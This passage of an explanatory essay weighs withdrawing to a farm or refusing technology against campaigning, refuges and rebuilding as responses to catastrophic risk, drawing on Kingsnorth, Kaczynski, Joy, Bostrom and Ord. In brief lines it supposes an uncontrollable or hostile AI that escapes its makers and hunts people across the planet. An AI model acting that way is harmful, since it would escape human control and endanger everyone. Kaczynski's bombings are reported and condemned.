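Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine* (2025) describes a combination of money, state power and technology that uproots people and removes every limit on what they do. He summarises his advice in *Six Ways to Resist the Machine* (Plough, 2025), borrowing the terms "raw" and "cooked" from James C. Scott's history of upland South-East Asia. Chinese officials called hill people raw if they lived beyond the state's control and cooked if they had submitted to it, though the officials did not fully trust the cooked either.

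A cooked refuser lives in ordinary society but refuses certain technologies. Kingsnorth will not own a smartphone, scan a QR code or use a state-run digital currency, and he has never willingly used an AI. He accepts that such refusals may shut a person out of some jobs and clubs. A raw refuser destroys the smartphone, sells the laptop and helps build a community that never goes online. Kingsnorth homeschools his children and grows vegetables, but he publishes on the internet, so he is cooked by his own definition. He suspects that many cooked refusers will eventually have to go raw or give up.

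In *Life with the Machines*, published in Mere Orthodoxy, Ian Harber asks how many people could afford to buy land and live from it without any outside connection. The budget for ten acres suggests that few could. Charles Carman, who reviewed the book for The New Atlantis in *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’*, complains that the Machine is too vague an idea to be right or wrong, since it covers capitalism, cities, ambition and a spiritual power. But he shares some of the worry, which he compares to suspecting a slow poisoning and becoming certain only when it is too late.

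Kingsnorth is an Orthodox Christian, and he promises that refusers will keep their souls. For him, refusal can succeed even if the refuser dies in the catastrophe along with everyone else. His argument may persuade someone who shares his faith, but it isn't evidence about who would survive. People can also practise his "cooked" form of refusal in a city flat.

### Kaczynski's argument and his murders

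Ted Kaczynski murdered three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He had taught mathematics at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. His argument matters here because he had tried withdrawal and decided it could not work.

In the summer of 1983, Kaczynski walked for two days to a favourite plateau and found that somebody had built a road across it. He later said he decided then to work on revenge instead of learning more wilderness skills. He gave two general reasons why withdrawal fails. First, a technology that is optional at first may become compulsory. Once most people own cars, for example, cities spread out until it is hard to live in them on foot. Second, restraint puts a group at a disadvantage to its competitors. A country that gives up fossil fuels, for example, leaves more for its rivals.

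Kelly partly agrees, accepting that choices such as vaccination and connection to a sewer became requirements. A family on a remote farm would face the same pressure, since it has to pay property tax in money and will probably need a car. But these burdens don't come close to making life there worthless, and many people still live with very little technology.

Kaczynski concluded that revolutionaries should destroy industrial society by any means. Moen (2018), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, finds that this conclusion depends on a moral assumption Kaczynski never defends. Kaczynski counts the harm technology does but almost none of the harm it prevents. He writes that people without modern medicine could accept the risk of disease stoically, but does not grant that people today might accept bureaucracy the same way. If a child's death from measles counts as much as a road through a forest, his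 case for destroying industry fails.

Kaczynski's predictions are also weak, because he says nobody can forecast how a complex society will develop, yet he is sure that industrial society must end in either human extinction or comfortable captivity. Moen points out that the revolution he wanted would have to succeed in every country at about the same time, because any country that kept its industry would gain an advantage over the rest. Kaczynski admitted that a collapse would bring starvation, and Kelly estimates that billions would die.

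Agreeing with Kaczynski about encroachment would not justify his murders. He chose his victims because of their work, but on his own theory the system did not depend on any particular person, so killing them could not have stopped it. Others have taken his ideas seriously without hurting anyone. In *Dark Ecology*, Kingsnorth worried that reading Kaczynski might change his life, and he later took up a smallholding.

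Kelly's main reply is that Kaczynski never left industrial society. His cabin was full of factory-made boots, snowshoes, buckets and food. He cycled to town, rented a car and drove to supermarkets in the city. Kelly adds that huge numbers of people leave smoky one-room huts for cities because they find more choices there, while almost nobody goes the other way.

The first point also applies to any family that takes steel tools, vaccinations and a solar panel to its farm. The family need not be ashamed of this, but it should know which supplies it depends on. Kelly's point about migration is weaker. A young man who leaves a poor village in Laos has no savings and no hospital nearby, so we can infer little from his choice about a retired couple with a pension who want to grow food.

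### Stopping only the dangerous technologies

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a narrower proposal in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine can multiply after its release. A small group might also make one without the rare materials and large factories that a nuclear weapon needs. Joy called for relinquishment, meaning that people would stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit the search for some kinds of knowledge. He called Kaczynski's acts murderous but, as Moen notes, admitted seeing some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning.

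Joy's best precedent for relinquishing a technology was biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 and an international treaty banned in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Relinquishment therefore needs inspectors with access to laboratories, and a household does nothing to provide them by giving up its own computer.

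The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. If only one person in ten million wanted to use one, there would be 800 such people in a world of eight billion.

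Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop an attack before it happens. He does not recommend this outright, and he stresses how badly a government could misuse it. He prefers to slow the most dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones where possible, because he thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would mean giving up too much.

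These measures could conflict with the wish to be left alone. If one person in a remote shed could kill millions, the police would have a strong reason to watch such places. Someone who wants governments to stop dangerous technologies may have to accept inspectors, registers and perhaps surveillance, which are among the things Rawles and Kingsnorth want to escape.

### If the whole world stayed simple

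If everybody gave up advanced technology for good, nobody could build a dangerous AI, but people would still face asteroids, eruptions and disease. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, which would be impossible without advanced technology. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 ruined harvests in Europe and New England the following summer, and today ships could bring grain from regions that escaped the cold. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it.

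The usual reply is that natural dangers are far less likely to end humanity than technological ones. Humans have lasted about 200,000 years. If natural dangers had a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping them out each year, they would have had only about a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. He puts the chance from all causes at about 1 in 6, with nearly all of that risk coming from human causes.

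On Ord's figures, a low-technology world would face as much risk from natural catastrophes over about 180,000 years as people now face from all sources in one century. The danger from asteroids is therefore a poor reason to reject simple living for the next few generations. Ordinary disease is a much better reason. Before industry and modern medicine, about half of all children died in childhood, and without them those deaths would return almost at once.

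Ord nevertheless rejects a permanent halt. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which includes a collapse from which people never recover. On this view, if the world stayed technologically simple forever, people would never achieve most of what they otherwise might, even if nobody died early. Someone who thinks a good village life is enough will not accept this, and estimates of asteroid risk cannot settle the disagreement.

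In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Phil Trammell give another reason not to stop inventing. Suppose living with today's technology carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A society that stopped inventing now would have a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years. A society that kept inventing might face a 0.2 percent chance each year for a century and then become safe, because as people grow richer they gain less from extra consumption and so will pay more for safety. Its total risk would be 18 percent.

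These numbers are mine, but they illustrate how Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model works. The model assumes that governments will buy the safety people can afford. It also works less well if the danger comes from the act of invention, such as a company first switching on an AI it cannot control, because hurrying does not make that moment safer. The comparison also does not cover a return to farming with hoes and oxen. A world without nuclear weapons or laboratories might have a much lower yearly risk than today's, but such farming could not feed eight billion people, so most of them would have to die or never be born.

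Keeping the world low-tech would also be difficult. People would remember that engines were possible, and the first country to build them again could dominate its neighbours. Moen thinks Kaczynski's revolutionaries would have to burn advanced libraries and imprison, brainwash or kill scientifically educated people. Only a very powerful government could keep that up for centuries, so people would have little of the freedom Kaczynski wanted.

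### Leaving or campaigning

A family on a farm still benefits if other people make AI safer. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. City people who do nothing about AI are free riders too, so moving does not make a family worse than its old neighbours. But if everyone who feared AI spent their time farming, nobody would be left to press for rules or do safety research.

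In the ten-year example, the farm saved an expected 0.012 lives in a family of four, before counting the extra deaths from farming itself. Campaigning would save the same expected number of lives if it cut the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people by 1 in 67 billion. A modest contribution might achieve that, though nobody can measure it, and a badly chosen campaign could do nothing or make matters worse. Almost all of the benefit would go to strangers, so a family that cares only about itself would still prefer the farm. A family that gives much weight to strangers has good reason to consider what else it could do with $30,000 a year.

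How much influence a person loses by leaving depends on the job. An engineer who decides whether an AI company releases a model would lose a lot, while a dentist would lose hardly any. A public resignation can increase a person's influence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and newspapers around the world reported his warning, which few people would have heard if he had quietly moved to a farm.

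A household can refuse a technology and also press for political limits on it. When a reader told Berry that it made more sense to correct the energy companies' mistakes than to refuse their product, Berry answered that he supported political pressure too. He objected to conservationists who wanted to restrain industry without changing what they bought. Kingsnorth, by contrast, gave up climate activism before he moved to rural Ireland in 2014, according to Commonweal.

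*Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* suggests that preparing could help persuade other people of the risk. When its author tells people that AI may well bring disaster within about 20 years, they do not take it seriously, partly because they would expect someone who believed it to live differently. Learning to live without electricity or supply chains would be evidence of sincerity, because few people would go to that trouble for a belief they did not hold.

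The author also acknowledges that people associate preppers with conspiracy theories and might therefore dismiss the warning about AI. Moving to a farm is an ambiguous signal too, since people also move to the country for religion, cheap land or pleasure. Even a sincere warning can be wrong. Gary North believed in the danger of the Y2K bug enough to move to Arkansas before it, but the banks kept working. An AI researcher who turns down a large salary sends a clearer signal without having to take up farming.

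A reply to the post raises a harder conflict between private safety and the common good. Its writer thinks the best personal preparation might be to invest in AI companies and use the profits to prepare later, but refuses to invest because the money would speed up the danger, which buying a farm would not do.

### What a refuge needs

Some researchers want refuges, places kept ready so that a few people can survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra set out the requirements in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015) and considered sites underground, under water and in space. A refuge resembles a remote farm in some ways, but its purpose is much harder to achieve.

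| Need | Refuge | Family farm |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | People already inside before anyone knows of an epidemic | Trips to town until the news arrives |
| Food | Stores for years, or a source that does not need sunlight | Usually enough until the next harvest |
| People | Enough to have children with unrelated partners | One family |
| Skills | Medicine, engineering and farming, with more than one expert in each | Whatever two adults know |
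| Continuity | An organisation that replaces staff and equipment | May end when the owners grow old |

Food is one of the cheaper items. At 250 kg of wheat per person a year, 150 people need about 188 tonnes for five years, which would cost roughly $47,000 at $250 a tonne. Paying them $50,000 a year each to live there would cost $7.5 million a year, probably for decades without a catastrophe.

Few private buyers would pay for a refuge designed to save humanity, because most of the people it would benefit have not been born and cannot contribute. Such a refuge is a public good, like the campaign for safer AI, so governments or charities would have to fund it. A billionaire's bunker may protect its owner, but the owner has little reason to fill it with young, fertile people who have farming and engineering skills.

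The philosopher Nick Beckstead was sceptical of special refuges in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015). Many people would survive some catastrophes without a refuge, while other catastrophes would kill even the people inside one. A refuge would make a difference only in the fairly narrow range between these cases, and submarine crews, government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. A hostile AI that could search the whole planet would probably fall outside that range.

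A settlement in space would offer more distance than a rural refuge, but it would have to replace a lot of equipment. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 residents need about 1,800 tonnes of new equipment a year, including enough for the population to grow by 1 percent. Turyshev cannot yet say when a settlement could survive without Earth. A refuge on Earth would need far less equipment because it already has air and gravity.

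Turyshev's rule that people must be able to notice, isolate and repair a failure before the reserve runs out also applies to farms. A family with a two-day water tank and a pump that takes five days to repair needs a bigger tank or a second source. Stores can cover a temporary shortage, but they will eventually run out if the household permanently uses more than it can replace.

### Rebuilding afterwards

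Ord thinks survivors would probably rebuild even after a very severe collapse. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and European civilisation continued. People in several parts of the world independently developed farming and cities without the books, improved crops and refined metal that modern survivors would find. But survivors would have less easily reached coal and oil, because earlier generations have burned much of it.

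Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined societies. Each society uses up a stock of resources, collapses when the stock runs out or disaster strikes, lies dormant, and then restarts with part of the stock. The two inputs that mattered most were how fast a society used its resources and how much it regained after a collapse.

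One of the ten, "Living with the Land", is a low-impact society, but it does worst. It begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then spends 100 years dormant and regains only 60 units, which last 24 years. This cycle repeats, so the society is active for about 38 percent of the 1,000 years.

That result is not evidence against simple living, because Blanco and colleagues chose the inputs to fit their stories rather than measuring them. They gave their low-impact society the fastest resource use of the ten societies. If it used 0.5 units a year, its stock would last 1,200 years and it would not collapse within the simulation. They also set its yearly chance of an outside disaster at zero, which leaves out the asteroids and eruptions that a simple society would find hard to withstand.

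Small farmers could be very useful in recovering from a catastrophe. Robin Hanson has suggested filling a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who already know how to live without industry. Kingsnorth wants people to build "monasteries", real or metaphorical, and recalls the Irish monks who preserved manuscripts and the craft of writing after Rome fell. A farmer who saves seed, trains oxen and teaches the neighbours' children to use a scythe preserves skills in a similar way. But the Amish and many millions of poor farmers already have such skills, so one more family of beginners adds very little to humanity's chances of recovery. The family would probably help more by giving a local library printed manuals on medicine, metalworking and seed saving, which doesn't require leaving town.
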